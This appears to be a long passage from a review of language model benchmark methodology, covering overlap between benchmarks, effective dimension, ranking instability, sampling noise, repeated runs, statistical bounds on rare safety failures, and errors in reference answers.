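The effective dimension of two benchmarks ranges from 2 when their scores are uncorrelated to 1 when they are perfectly correlated. It is 1.6 at a correlation of 0.5 and 1.04 at a correlation of 0.96. For k benchmarks that all have the same correlation r with one another, the effective dimension is k / (1 + (k − 1) × r²).

The effective number of scenarios from sampling theory has a formula similar to the one for effective dimension, but it depends on correlations in how far a model's lead on each scenario departs from its overall lead. Effective dimension depends on correlations between the scores themselves, which also rise when some models are better at everything.

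### How much overlap researchers have found

In an early study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed HELM data from 29 models on 27 tasks and found an average correlation of 0.56 between tasks. Three factors accounted for 82% of the variance, which the team interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word of a text). However, 29 models are very few for 27 tasks, and the three-factor model fit poorly, scoring 0.70 on an index where 1 is perfect. A Bayesian analysis, which works better with small samples, grouped most of the tasks similarly.

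The figure of 0.56 also suggests that the near-zero correlations in the IBM study's matrix come from a mistake, although the two studies used somewhat different tasks and models.

Later studies with more models found even stronger overlap. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) includes a factor analysis of 156 models on ten popular benchmarks, in which a single factor explains 75% of the variance. Every benchmark loads above 0.76 on that factor.

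Sha and Zhao studied the largest pool, 4,576 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which also supplied the data for tinyBenchmarks and metabench. In 2024, the leaderboard replaced its original tests with IFEval (following precise instructions), BBH (difficult tasks from BIG-bench), MATH (competition problems), GPQA (graduate-level science), MuSR (reasoning about long stories) and MMLU-Pro. These six benchmarks had an effective dimension of 1.66 across the models, the same as six benchmarks with a correlation of 0.72 between every pair. BBH and MMLU-Pro ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96. The correlation was at least 0.88 in all seven subgroups examined, such as Llama models or models with over 30 billion parameters.

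Removing MMLU-Pro changed the effective dimension by less than 0.02. Removing IFEval changed it by 0.30, more than removing any other benchmark, because IFEval had the weakest correlations with the rest. A model's knowledge and reasoning apparently predict each other better than they predict whether it does exactly what an instruction asks, such as keeping to a word limit.

The pattern extends beyond text. Navasardyan and Davtyan (2026), in *A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy*, collected scores for 51 models on 12 benchmarks of spatial understanding, a skill robots need, and ran 159 missing evaluations themselves. The average rank correlation between benchmarks was 0.49. When they predicted each benchmark from the other eleven, R² ranged from 0.32 to 0.73. Two pairs were close substitutes, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.86. In one of these pairs, the model has to point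 to a place in an image on both benchmarks.

Much of this overlap had little to do with spatial ability. Navasardyan and Davtyan estimated each model's general ability from nine general benchmarks, including tests of document reading and graduate-level science. The main direction of variation in the spatial scores had a correlation of 0.95 with this estimate. After they subtracted the part of the spatial scores that general ability predicted, the average size of the correlations between spatial benchmarks fell from 0.49 to 0.25, and the number of pairs above 0.5 fell from 34 to six. The two pointing benchmarks still had a correlation of 0.80, so they do repeat each other.

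### How few scenarios reproduce a ranking

If scenarios overlap this much, a few of them should be enough to reproduce the full ranking. Subramani, Gomez and Diab (2025) tested this in *SimBA* on HELM, MMLU and BigBenchLite. They compared datasets using only models' scores, then built a subset by repeatedly adding the dataset most similar to those not yet covered. They judged the subset by its coverage, which is the correlation between models' mean win rates on the subset and on the full benchmark.

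| Benchmark | Models | Datasets | Datasets needed for 95% coverage | Needed if chosen at random | Pairs with no clear relationship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 29 | 16 | 1 | 2.5 | 37.5% |
| MMLU | 79 | 58 | 1 | 2.3 | 7.7% |
| BigBenchLite | 45 | 74 | 21 | 25.2 | 61.6% |

The last column gives the share of dataset pairs for which neither a straight line nor a simple curve could predict half the variance of one dataset from the other. This share differs greatly among the three benchmarks. MMLU's subjects are nearly interchangeable for ranking models, while most BigBenchLite datasets are largely unrelated. Random choice did almost as well as the algorithm, so the small subsets work more because of overlap within the benchmarks than because of careful selection.

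Subramani and colleagues also report near-zero error when they predict a model's scores on the remaining datasets. For HELM, the summary errors of the two best methods were 0.004 and 0.005. These are squared errors on a scale from 0 to 1, so 0.005 corresponds to a miss of about seven percentage points, which would be large in a comparison of two leading models. They also tested the predictions on few models, with only six for HELM.

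Two years earlier, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023) asked a similar question about BIG-bench in *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* They trained a small neural network on about 56,000 published results to predict a score from the model's family and size, the task and the number of demonstrations. R² was above 95% for randomly held-out results, but only 86% when both the model family and the task were new. Even 86% overstates how well the method would rank models, because the variance it explains includes differences between easy and hard tasks.

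Ye and colleagues then searched for the subset of tasks that best predicted the rest. They found one a third the size of BIG-bench Hard, a popular selection of tasks that were difficult for earlier models, that was just as informative about new model families. Picking tasks from different clusters also worked well. Choosing tasks for difficulty alone does not stop them from repeating one another.

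The subset of benchmarks that best reproduces the full ranking is not always the most varied. Among all four-benchmark subsets of the Open LLM Leaderboard, IFEval, BBH, MATH and MMLU-Pro came closest to the full ranking, with a Kendall's tau of 0.94. This subset includes both members of the most redundant pair. The full average counts their shared ability twice, so a subset matches it best by doing the same. When Sha and Zhao instead used three benchmarks chosen for their independence (IFEval, MATH and MuSR), tau was 0.84 and only five of the top ten models stayed in the top ten.

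Double counting also changes the ranks of individual models. When Navasardyan and Davtyan merged each of their two substitute pairs into one column, 22 of the 51 models moved by three or more places. GPT-4o, which is relatively weak at pointing, rose nine places. They don't present the new ranking as the correct one, since a robot's owner may well want pointing to count twice. But that extra weight should reflect a decision about how much pointing matters, and here it was a side effect of how many pointing tests were popular.

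### Labels are a poor guide to overlap

Models' scores in different benchmark categories often rise and fall together. HELM draws its scenarios from a taxonomy of uses, on the reasonable assumption that different uses call for different abilities. MMLU-Pro has 14 subjects, from biology to law, but in Sha and Zhao's data the average rank correlation between subjects was 0.95, and between mathematics and physics it was 0.99. The subjects together had an effective dimension of 1.1. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether models call software tools correctly, has 20 categories that fell into seven groups. Three of the categories, simple calls in Python, Java and JavaScript, formed one group.

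BigCodeBench, by contrast, has a single label, practical programming, but the highest effective dimension of the 22 benchmarks in the study. A hundred tasks that all used the same software library were about as varied, by this measure, as a hundred drawn from seven libraries. When Sha and Zhao instead picked the hundred tasks that the same models tended to pass, the effective dimension fell by almost half. They conclude that variety comes more from a task's logical demands than from its topic.

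These comparisons require scores from many models, which a new scenario doesn't have. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), from the Qwen team at Alibaba, proposes a substitute that needs no scores and only one pass through one model. It uses sparse autoencoders, networks that break down a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. If two benchmarks activate the same features in the model, they probably test similar things.

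*Qwen-Scope* found that 63% of the features that GSM8K activates also appear with MATH, while only 10% of MATH's features appear with GSM8K. This fits their content, since GSM8K has grade-school problems and MATH has competition problems. The overlap alone doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that a suite with MATH can safely drop GSM8K, because 37% of GSM8K's features are missing from MATH and the paper doesn't report how a ranking changes without GSM8K.

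To check the method, the team compared feature overlap with the correlation of scores for 28 pairs of benchmarks. The correlation between the two measures was 0.68. It would have been higher, they argue, if longer training did not improve scores on everything at once, which makes even unrelated benchmarks appear similar. They call this a "rising tide" and correct for it with a partial correlation, using MMLU to stand for general ability:

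partial correlation = (r₁₂ − r₁ × r₂) / √((1 − r₁²) × (1 − r₂²))

Here r₁₂ is the correlation between the two benchmarks, and r₁ and r₂ are their correlations with MMLU. If r₁₂ is 0.85 and r₁ and r₂ are both 0.9, the partial correlation is only 0.04 ÷ 0.19, or 0.21. Two benchmarks that look like near-duplicates may therefore share little beyond general ability. After the correction, the agreement between feature overlap and scores rose from 0.68 to 0.76.

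*Qwen-Scope* also applies the idea to the examples within a benchmark. For 17 benchmarks, the team added random examples and measured how quickly the ranking of 26 partly trained models settled and how quickly the set of activated features stopped growing. The two measures had a rank correlation of about 0.85. GSM8K was among the more redundant benchmarks, although it has fewer than half as many questions as MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of part of MMLU. The number of examples a scenario needs therefore depends on how much its examples repeat one another, and a builder may be able to estimate this repetition before testing any models.

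### Diverse benchmarks have less stable rankings

Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, found that variety also has a drawback. They treat a benchmark as an election in which tasks vote on models. Arrow's theorem, a 1950 result about voting, then applies to any ranking that uses only the order of the models on each of three or more tasks. Such a ranking cannot always meet three reasonable conditions at once: no single task decides everything, a model that beats another on every task ranks above it, and the order of two models does not depend on which other models are included. HELM's mean win rate violates the third condition, as the earlier example with models A, B and C showed.

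Their measure of diversity is how much the tasks disagree about the order of the models. With n tasks and m models, one adds up each model's ranks over all the tasks. Let D be the sum of the squared distances between these totals and their average. Then

diversity = 1 − 12 × D / (n² × (m³ − m))

If one task gives the order A, B, C and another gives B, A, C, the rank totals for A, B and C are 3, 3 and 6, and their average is 4. D, the sum of the squared differences from that average, is 1 + 1 + 4 = 6, so diversity is 1 − 72/96, or 0.25. Diversity is 0 when tasks agree completely and 1 when two tasks give opposite orders.

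Sensitivity is the largest change in the ranking that an irrelevant alteration can cause. For benchmarks that average scores, Zhang and Hardt replaced some of a task's reference answers with random ones, which shrinks the gaps between models on that task but should not change their order. Replacing half the answers would turn a 20-point lead into a 10-point one, halving the task's influence on the average. For benchmarks that use win rates, such as HELM, they started with the top fifth of the models and added some of the weaker ones. In both cases they searched for the alteration that changed the ranking most.

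| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Diversity | Share of model pairs that change order | Largest move, as a share of the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 8 | 28 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| GLUE | 9 | 87 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.72 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard, original tests | 6 | 100 | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.86 |

Diversity and the share of reordered pairs had a correlation of 0.96 across seven benchmarks that average scores and three artificial or single-task ones included for comparison. The seven, which included BIG-bench Hard with 27 tasks and 107 models, all lay roughly on a line between a benchmark that repeats one task and a benchmark of random scores. For benchmarks that use win rates, the correlation was weaker, at 0.61. This group had eleven benchmarks, including three HELM rankings of 67 models, which covered accuracy on 16 tasks, fairness on 14 and robustness on 14. Zhang and Hardt suspect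 that missing results, which they had to fill in for HELM, weakened the correlation. In more than half of the eleven, adding weaker models could move one of the top models by at least half the length of the list.

The trade-off follows largely from the definitions. Changing the tasks' influence can't change the models' average order much if that order is the same on every task, but it can if the order differs between tasks. The search also looked for the worst case, which for some benchmarks meant randomising up to 99% of a task's answers, something nobody would do to a real benchmark. The figures show how far a ranking depends on the weights of its tasks, but not how likely it is to change under ordinary choices.

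Sha and Zhao tested milder changes by drawing 10,000 random sets of weights for the six benchmarks on the Open LLM Leaderboard. The top model changed in 38% of draws when any set of weights was equally likely, and in 12% when the weights stayed close to equal. The model that leads under equal weights ranks 441st on MATH.

When models that do well on one task tend to do poorly on another, one average can't represent both. If two equally spread benchmarks have a correlation of r, their average has a correlation of √((1 + r)/2) with each, and no other positive weighting raises the lower of the two correlations above that value. The average of BBH and MMLU-Pro has a correlation of 0.99 with each, so it represents both closely. In one group of 188 models, MATH and MuSR had a correlation of −0.64, so no positively weighted average of the two can have a correlation above 0.42 with both.

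The instability arises partly because different models are better at different things, so none of this is an argument for narrow benchmarks.

### How a redundant benchmark can still be unstable

SimBA and Perlitz and colleagues report nearly the same level of agreement but draw opposite conclusions from it. For normally distributed scores, a correlation of 0.95 corresponds to a Kendall's tau of about 0.80, and tau was about 0.81 when Perlitz and colleagues redrew HELM's scenarios. SimBA describes this as covering nearly the whole benchmark, while Perlitz and colleagues consider it unreliable. At this level of agreement, about one pair of models in ten is in the wrong order, which is about 40 pairs for 29 models. Those pairs are mostly models of similar strength.

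A small example shows how high correlation and frequent swaps fit together.

| Model | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 82 | 80 |
| B | 80 | 82 |
| C | 52 | 50 |
| D | 50 | 52 |
| E | 22 | 20 |
| F | 20 | 22 |

The two scenarios rank different models first and reverse the order within every pair of close rivals, even though the correlation between these scores is 0.997 and the effective dimension is 1.003. By either measure, scenario 2 is not worth paying for, but the correlation would be −1 if the table contained only A and B. One scenario is enough to tell whether A is better than F, but relying on it alone would mislead someone choosing between A and B.

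Removing MMLU-Pro from the Open LLM Leaderboard had a similar effect. The benchmark added almost nothing to the effective dimension, and the rankings with and without it had a Kendall's tau of 0.946. But without it, the leading model dropped to fourth place, and 1,477 of the 4,576 models moved by more than 100 places. A hundred places is only about 2% of the list, so most of these moves were still swaps between models with similar scores.

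The correlation between scenarios depends on which models are in the pool. Suppose a model's score on a scenario is its general ability plus a departure specific to that scenario, and the departures are independent with a standard deviation of 5.7 points. One model's lead over another then varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of 8 points, as in the earlier illustration. The rows below assume unlimited examples and differ only in the spread of general ability.

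| Standard deviation of general ability | Correlation between two scenarios | Effective dimension of 16 scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 0.93 | 1.2 |
| 10 points | 0.76 | 1.7 |
| 5 points | 0.44 | 4.1 |
| 2 points | 0.11 | 13.5 |

The scenarios and the difficulty of separating two close models are the same in every row. If one model is 2 points better in general, it scores lower than the other on 40% of single scenarios, and 16% of the time when scores are averaged over 16 scenarios. An effective dimension of 1.2 therefore doesn't mean that 15 of the 16 scenarios are unnecessary. The effective number of scenarios, which depends on the correlation between departures, is 16 in all four rows.

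Real pools show similar shifts. Among the top 100 models on the original Open LLM Leaderboard, Zhang and Hardt's diversity of 0.82 corresponds to an average rank correlation of about 0.02 between its six tests. Six random orders would give a diversity of about 0.83. Across all 4,576 models, the later six tests seem to measure fewer than two things. These results come from different tests as well as different pools, and choosing models by their average score lowers correlations further, because a model that reaches the top 100 despite a weak result on one test must have done especially well on others.

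Sha and Zhao found that the correlation between MATH and MuSR scores changed sign depending on which models they included. Among the 188 well-known models they selected, those that did better on MATH tended to do worse on MuSR (the correlation of −0.64 mentioned above), but across the full leaderboard the correlation was +0.50. They attribute most of the reversal to the mix of model sizes, since larger models do better on both, though the correlation among the 188 stayed negative after they adjusted for size.

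They also sorted all the models by average score and calculated the effective dimension for 500 models at a time. It fell from 2.65 among the weakest models to 1.40 among fairly strong ones, then rose to 2.52 among the strongest. A benchmark builder who removed scenarios because they seemed redundant across the whole leaderboard could be removing the ones that distinguish the top models from one another.

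### Noise can look like new information

Sampling error can produce a low correlation between two scenarios even when they measure the same thing. Suppose two scenarios test exactly the same ability, and the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 5 points around an average of 70%. With 50 examples in each scenario, sampling error has a standard deviation of 6.5 points. The correlation between the measured scores is then 25/(25 + 42), or 0.37, and the effective dimension is 1.76. With 1,000 examples, the correlation is 0.92 and the effective dimension is 1.08. Cutting examples would therefore make this benchmark look more diverse, even though both scenarios still test the same ability.

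Pure noise has a high effective dimension, about T × N / (T + N) for random right and wrong answers from N models on T tasks. A random table the size of SWE-bench Verified's, with 500 tasks and 134 agents, would have an effective dimension of about 106, whereas the real one has 7.9. BigCodeBench's effective dimension was 29, but only eight of its directions were stronger than chance would produce. When Sha and Zhao split the models into random halves, only the first direction appeared clearly in both, and the second appeared less reliably. They therefore treat effective dimension as an upper limit, useful for comparing benchmarks and finding duplicates.

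Navasardyan and Davtyan give a similar warning about RealWorldQA and RoboSpatial, the benchmarks that were hardest to predict from the others. Too few questions can't be the main reason, because sampling error accounts for only about 8% of the variance between models on RoboSpatial, which has 350 questions and scores near 50%, and about 4% on RealWorldQA, which has 765 questions. But many of the scores come from developers' own reports, which may use different prompts and scoring rules, and such differences would also make a benchmark hard to predict.

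A builder can separate noise from real differences by splitting a scenario's examples into two random halves and correlating the models' scores on them. For halves of equal size, this correlation estimates the reliability of one half. Psychometrics then has a standard correction for the correlation between two scenarios:

corrected correlation = measured correlation / √(reliability of scenario 1 × reliability of scenario 2)

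In the case with 50 examples per scenario, both reliabilities are 0.37, so the corrected correlation is 1, which reveals the duplicate. The reliabilities must be calculated for the same number of examples as the measured correlation. Splitting the examples doesn't reveal errors that affect a whole scenario, such as a prompt that suits one model. To find those, the evaluator has to rerun the scenario with other prompts.

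### Which scenarios are worth adding

A new scenario helps show which model is better in general if models reproducibly score above or below their overall level on it, in a pattern unlike those in the existing scenarios. IFEval is a good candidate on the Open LLM Leaderboard. A second pointing test would be a poor choice for a suite that already has one. Burnell and colleagues found a reason why such differences arise. In HELM's data, models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (correlation 0.44) but worse at predicting ordinary text (−0.50). A change in training can raise scores on one group of scenarios and lower them on another, and a benchmark that covers only one group would miss the effect on the other.

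Adding a scenario that repeats an existing one can make a ranking less reliable. In the earlier illustration, 16 independent scenarios give a standard error of 2 points, ignoring the error from examples. A seventeenth independent scenario lowers it to 1.94. An exact duplicate of one of the 16 raises it to 2.05, because that scenario now counts twice, which helps whichever model happens to do well on it.

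## Conclusions that still need many examples

Cutting examples does little harm to a rough ranking of models that differ widely in strength. But a company choosing between two leading models for a single job may need 20,000 examples to detect a one-point gap, and even HELM's full set of examples could not reliably show which of its top two models was better.

### Gaps between leading models

Arena (2026) is a public leaderboard where people read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. On November 22, 2026, its chat ranking covered 427 models and 9.2 million votes, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon in first place. Arena converts votes into ratings on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. The gap between two ratings gives the chance that the higher-rated model wins a vote:

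chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

A model rated 100 points above another has a 64% chance of beating it, and a model rated 4 points above has a 50.6% chance. The rows below come from an Arena snapshot taken in the same month, which gives each rating a margin of error and each model a range of possible ranks.

| Place | Developer | Rating | Votes | Possible places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
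| 1 | Google | 1526 ± 10 | 4,273 | 1 to 3 |
| 2 | Google | 1522 ± 5 | 20,779 | 1 to 3 |
| 3 | Meta | 1511 ± 6 | 12,696 | 1 to 8 |
| 4 | Anthropic | 1507 ± 6 | 15,793 | 3 to 10 |
| 6 | Anthropic | 1503 ± 3 | 84,375 | 3 to 11 |
| 24 | Moonshot | 1485 ± 10 | 3,995 | 9 to 50 |
| 149 | Anthropic | 1414 ± 2 | 153,897 | 130 to 158 |

The ranges fit the rule that one model certainly ranks above another only if their intervals don't overlap. The top two are therefore clearly ahead of the fourth model but not of the third, and the order of the top two is unresolved. If people voted only on that pair, detecting a preference of 50.6% with the usual 80% power would take about 59,000 votes.

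Many models have around 60,000 votes and a margin of ±4. To rank one such model above another, the rule requires a gap of more than 8 points, which corresponds to winning 51.2% of the votes between them. That gap is small, but so many models have similar scores that their possible ranks still span wide ranges. The model in 149th place, for example, has more votes than almost any other but could rank anywhere from 130th to 158th. Narrowing the second-placed model's margin from ±5 to ±1 would take 25 times as many votes, or about 520,000.

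### Small test sets and repeated runs

Many tests of mathematical reasoning are much smaller by comparison. AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students, supplies 30 questions a year, so each question is worth 3.3 percentage points. Models usually pick their words partly at random, and a number called the seed determines what they pick. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine small reasoning models 20 times each with different seeds. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs, with the largest on AIME and on AMC, a set of 40 questions.

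The upper end of that range, 15 points, is too high to be a standard deviation. If a model answers 30 questions independently, its score can't have a standard deviation above 0.5/√30, or 9.1 points. In the study's ten-run results, the largest standard deviation for the 2024 AIME questions is 8.9. Fifteen points is more plausible as the gap between a model's best and worst runs. Either way, a single run on 30 questions is nearly useless for comparing models of similar strength. On MATH500, which has 500 questions, one DeepSeek model's standard deviation was 0.3 points, compared with 4.8 on AIME.

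Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on tests this small. Several apparent advances disappeared in their reruns. For example, the developers of the Open-RS models had reported large gains from further training of that DeepSeek model, but over ten runs Open-RS1 scored 28.9% on the 2024 AIME questions and the original scored 28.7%.

Reruns don't remove the error from the choice of questions. Suppose a model has its own chance of success on each question, and these chances have a variance of v_q across all the questions that the examiners might have set. Let v_r be the average variance of a single answer to a given question. With n questions and R runs,

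variance of the average score = v_q/n + v_r/(n × R)

Increasing R shrinks only the second term. If a competition happens to include three geometry problems of a kind that the model can never solve, the model will fail all three in every run. We can estimate both terms for the DeepSeek model from its average of 28.7% and its standard deviation between runs of 4.8 points.

| Design | Calls | Error from the runs | Error from the choice of questions | Standard error |
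|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 questions, one run | 30 | 4.8 | 6.7 | 8.3 |
| 30 questions, ten runs | 300 | 1.5 | 6.7 | 6.9 |
| 30 questions, unlimited runs | unlimited | 0 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| 300 questions, one run | 300 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 2.6 |

Using ten times as many calls to rerun the same questions lowers the standard error by only a sixth, while using them on new questions lowers it by more than two thirds. However, new competition problems of the same standard are scarce, and existing ones can always be rerun.

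The same DeepSeek model averaged 22.3% on the 2025 questions, also over ten runs. That is 6.4 points lower, but two sets of 30 questions would typically differ by about that much or more for this reason alone. Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret some models' smaller gains on the 2025 questions as a sign that training had overfitted to the older ones. One of these models, FastCuRL, led the DeepSeek model by 7.6 points on the 2024 questions and 4.7 on the 2025 ones. The 2.9-point decrease in its lead is only one standard error, even counting just the noise between runs. Overfitting is possible, but 30 questions are too few to distinguish it from an unlucky draw.

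Small variation between reruns can also give false confidence, because reruns don't show how much scores would change with different questions. *Socio-Foundation* (2026), a paper on simulating the behaviour of individual people, repeated its evaluation five times and found standard deviations below 0.6 points on its main measures. The paper correctly describes this as repeatability on fixed test sets. Reruns on one machine also miss the effect of hardware. In tests by Hochlehnert and colleagues, one model's AIME score shifted by up to 8 points across five computing clusters.

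AIME is no longer much use for comparing the strongest models. According to Vals AI's *AIME* (2026), an archived leaderboard, the best score in April 2026 was 98.13% and the next two were both 96.88%, a gap of less than half a question on a 30-question set.

### Being right every time

Repeated runs also help test whether a model succeeds on every attempt, which some users need. A model that reads invoices correctly 97% of the time may do well in a test but still be unusable without supervision.

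In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture without steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three variants that change details such as names or layout but keep the same logic. Every model answered every question six times.

The strictest score is the chance of getting 16 answers right, four on each question in a family. For a question that a model answered correctly c times out of six, the chance that four answers picked at random from the six are all correct is

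(number of ways to pick 4 from c) / (number of ways to pick 4 from 6)

A question scores 1 for six correct answers, 1/3 for five and 1/15 for four. The family's score is the product of its four question scores, so one wrong answer among the 24 cuts it from 1 to 1/3.

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on single answers but averaged only 86% on the family measure. If errors had been independent and equally likely on every question, the average would have been about 60%. If each model had always missed the same few questions and always got the others right, it would have been about 88%. The leading models' errors are therefore mostly repeatable. Across all 18 models, Kelly and colleagues attribute roughly half of the shortfall to questions a model never got right and half to questions it sometimes got right.

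Variants, a form of breadth within a scenario, added a lot of information here. Among the top 12 models, results within a family had a correlation of only 0.09 to 0.20, so a family's four questions gave as much information as 2.5 to 3.1 unrelated ones. On GSM-Symbolic, whose variants are much more alike, four questions would have given only as much as 1.2 unrelated ones. When one of these models failed any question in a family, it usually failed only one of the four, and that question was no more likely to be the original than any one of the variants. A test with only the originals would have missed most of the families that contained a failure.

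The stricter family measure widens the gaps between models but also the margins of error. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on single answers and by 29.4 on the family measure, a clear difference. The top two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, scored 97.8% ± 1.5 and 97.3% ± 1.5 on single answers. On the family measure, they scored 92.4% ± 4.3 and 86.9% ± 5.2, so 136 families were still too few to separate them clearly.

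These percentages don't describe everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in a test panel had failed. This makes failures easier to study but more common than usual. Other work has found similar gaps. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 voice assistants on 213 simulated customer calls, repeating each call several times. The median difference between the share of calls in which a system met the accuracy standard at least once and the share in which it did so every time was 44 percentage points.

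### Rare failures

Some failures matter even if they are far too rare to affect an average. Suppose a safety scenario tests whether a model gives dangerous instructions, and the model refuses correctly in all n tries. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

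Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, the left side is close to −n × p, so the upper bound is about 3/n.

| Tries without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures per million uses at that rate | Chance of seeing a failure if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 | over 99.9% |

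A hundred examples per scenario may be enough to rank models on summarisation, but finding no failures on a hundred dangerous requests is weak evidence that a model is safe. It also can't distinguish a safe model from a much safer one. If one model fails once in 1,000 requests and another once in 10,000, there is about a 90% chance that neither will fail in 100 tries.

If a model has no failures in 16 safety scenarios of 100 examples each, the upper bound on its average failure rate is 3/1,600, or about 0.2%. But any failures it does have could all be in one scenario, such as advice on making weapons, and the bound for that scenario is still 3%. A broad safety benchmark is better at revealing that a kind of failure exists, but the evaluator needs many examples of that kind to show that it is rare.

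The 3/n rule assumes independent tries that resemble real use. Running ten prompts 100 times each gives 1,000 tries, but they provide little evidence of how the model will handle an eleventh prompt. The rule doesn't cover deliberate attacks either, because attackers search for prompts that work. Evaluators can also choose prompts that are likely to cause failures, as Kelly and colleagues did. This finds failures with fewer examples, but the resulting rate no longer measures how often ordinary users will encounter them.

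Perfect scores also occur in ordinary capability tests. In *Humanity's First Exam*, 14 of the 18 models scored 100% on the most lenient measure, which requires only one correct answer out of 16. With 136 families, Kelly and colleagues give an interval from 97.3% to 100%, so the failure rate could be as high as 2.7%. This bound is slightly higher than 3/136 because a two-sided 95% interval allows only 2.5% for error in each direction, which raises the 3 to 3.7.

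### Small groups within a scenario

An average over 1,000 examples can hide poor results for a small group of users. If 5% of the examples are in one dialect, that dialect has only 50. At 80% accuracy, the standard error is 1.3 points for the whole scenario but 5.7 points for the dialect. The gap between the dialect and the rest would have to be about 16 points to be detected with 80% power. If the builder cuts the scenario to 100 examples, only five are in the dialect, and one wrong answer moves its score by 20 points. Combining two characteristics also shrinks the sample. If a tenth of the original 50 dialect examples concern medicine, only five cover medical questions in that dialect.

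Drawing more examples at random is wasteful, since it takes 20,000 to get 1,000 in the dialect. Collecting examples from the group directly and giving them less weight in the overall average is better, but the benchmark's builder has to know in advance which groups matter.

*PsycheMME* (2026), a benchmark of how well models understand social situations in videos, shows that a fairly large sample can leave few questions for each capability. Five people each answered the same 300 questions, which cover eight capabilities, for an average of fewer than 38 per capability. They were right 91.9% of the time on one capability with 47 questions and 79.4% on another with 35. The standard error of that 12.5-point difference is 3.5 points if the five people's answers to a question are independent, but 7.9 points if everyone finds the same questions hard. In the second case, the two capabilities may be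 equally difficult.

Arena's votes divide up in the same way. In the overall snapshot, Google's top-rated model had 4,273 votes and a margin of ±10. In one of Arena's narrower rankings, the leading Google model has 605 votes and a margin of ±25. In another, the leader has 1,022 votes and could belong anywhere from first to 13th, while the top model in the overall ranking could belong in only three places.

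*Humanity's First Exam* has 136 task families, 18 of which test reasoning and language. GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon were 16 points apart over all 136 families, but both scored 88.9% on those 18, with an interval from 72% to 100%. That interval is so wide that a reader who cares mainly about reasoning can conclude very little from the tie.

### Which tests separate models

The number of examples needed also depends on how clearly a test distinguishes models in the first place. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, studied this for developers who train small models to decide which training data to use for a large one. They define

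signal = largest gap between any two models' scores / average score

noise = standard deviation of one model's scores late in training / its average score

and divide the first by the second. The noise here comes from the model changing slightly between saved versions near the end of training, while the questions stay the same. Across benchmarks, this ratio explained about 63% of the variance in how often small models put two training datasets in the same order as large models did. Neither signal nor noise alone was a good predictor.

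| Benchmark | Ratio for models of about 1.5 billion parameters | Ratio for models of about 32 billion |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 39.8 | 8.2 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 28.2 | 27.2 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 14.5 | 5.2 |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 2.3 | 10.2 |

HellaSwag separated small models very well but became less useful as larger models approached similar scores. MATH became more useful as models grew, because small models could barely solve any of it. A benchmark builder therefore can't use the same number of examples for every generation of models. One very weak model in the pool can also inflate a test's signal-to-noise ratio, since signal depends on the largest gap between models, so a test with a high ratio may still be unable to separate two leading models.

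Heineman and colleagues found that every benchmark they subsampled improved as it grew to about 1,000 examples, and some gained little beyond that. Quality could matter more than size. Scores on 300 questions from ARC-Easy, a school science test, were less noisy than scores on more than 30,000 questions written by a language model. The 16 MMLU subjects with the highest signal-to-noise ratios had a higher ratio together than all 57, and they predicted the order of large models correctly 2.6 percentage points more often. Some of that gain may come from picking the best subjects after seeing the results. Dropping 41 subjects also changes what the test covers, which is acceptable for choosing training data but defeats the purpose of a holistic benchmark.

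### Wrong reference answers

Low-quality subjects may be noisy partly because their answer keys contain mistakes. An earlier audit found 20 MMLU subjects in which at least 5% of the questions had errors, and ten of these were among the 20 subjects with the lowest ratios. Heineman and colleagues treat this overlap as evidence of a link, but it is weak evidence because about seven of the 20 would be expected there by chance.

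Errors in the reference answers distort a benchmark's scores. If 5% of the reference answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 95%. A model with a true error rate of 1% appears to have an error rate of about 6%, and one with a true rate of 3% appears to have a rate of about 8%. The second model makes three times as many mistakes, but its measured error rate is only a third higher. Adding more examples with the same share of errors would narrow the confidence interval around these misleading figures without correcting them.

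Rare failures are the hardest to measure because errors in the reference answers can outnumber them. If a model's true failure rate is 1 in 1,000 and 1% of the reference answers are wrong, a test of 10,000 examples will produce about ten real failures and 100 false ones. To find the real ones, an evaluator has to check every apparent failure by hand.

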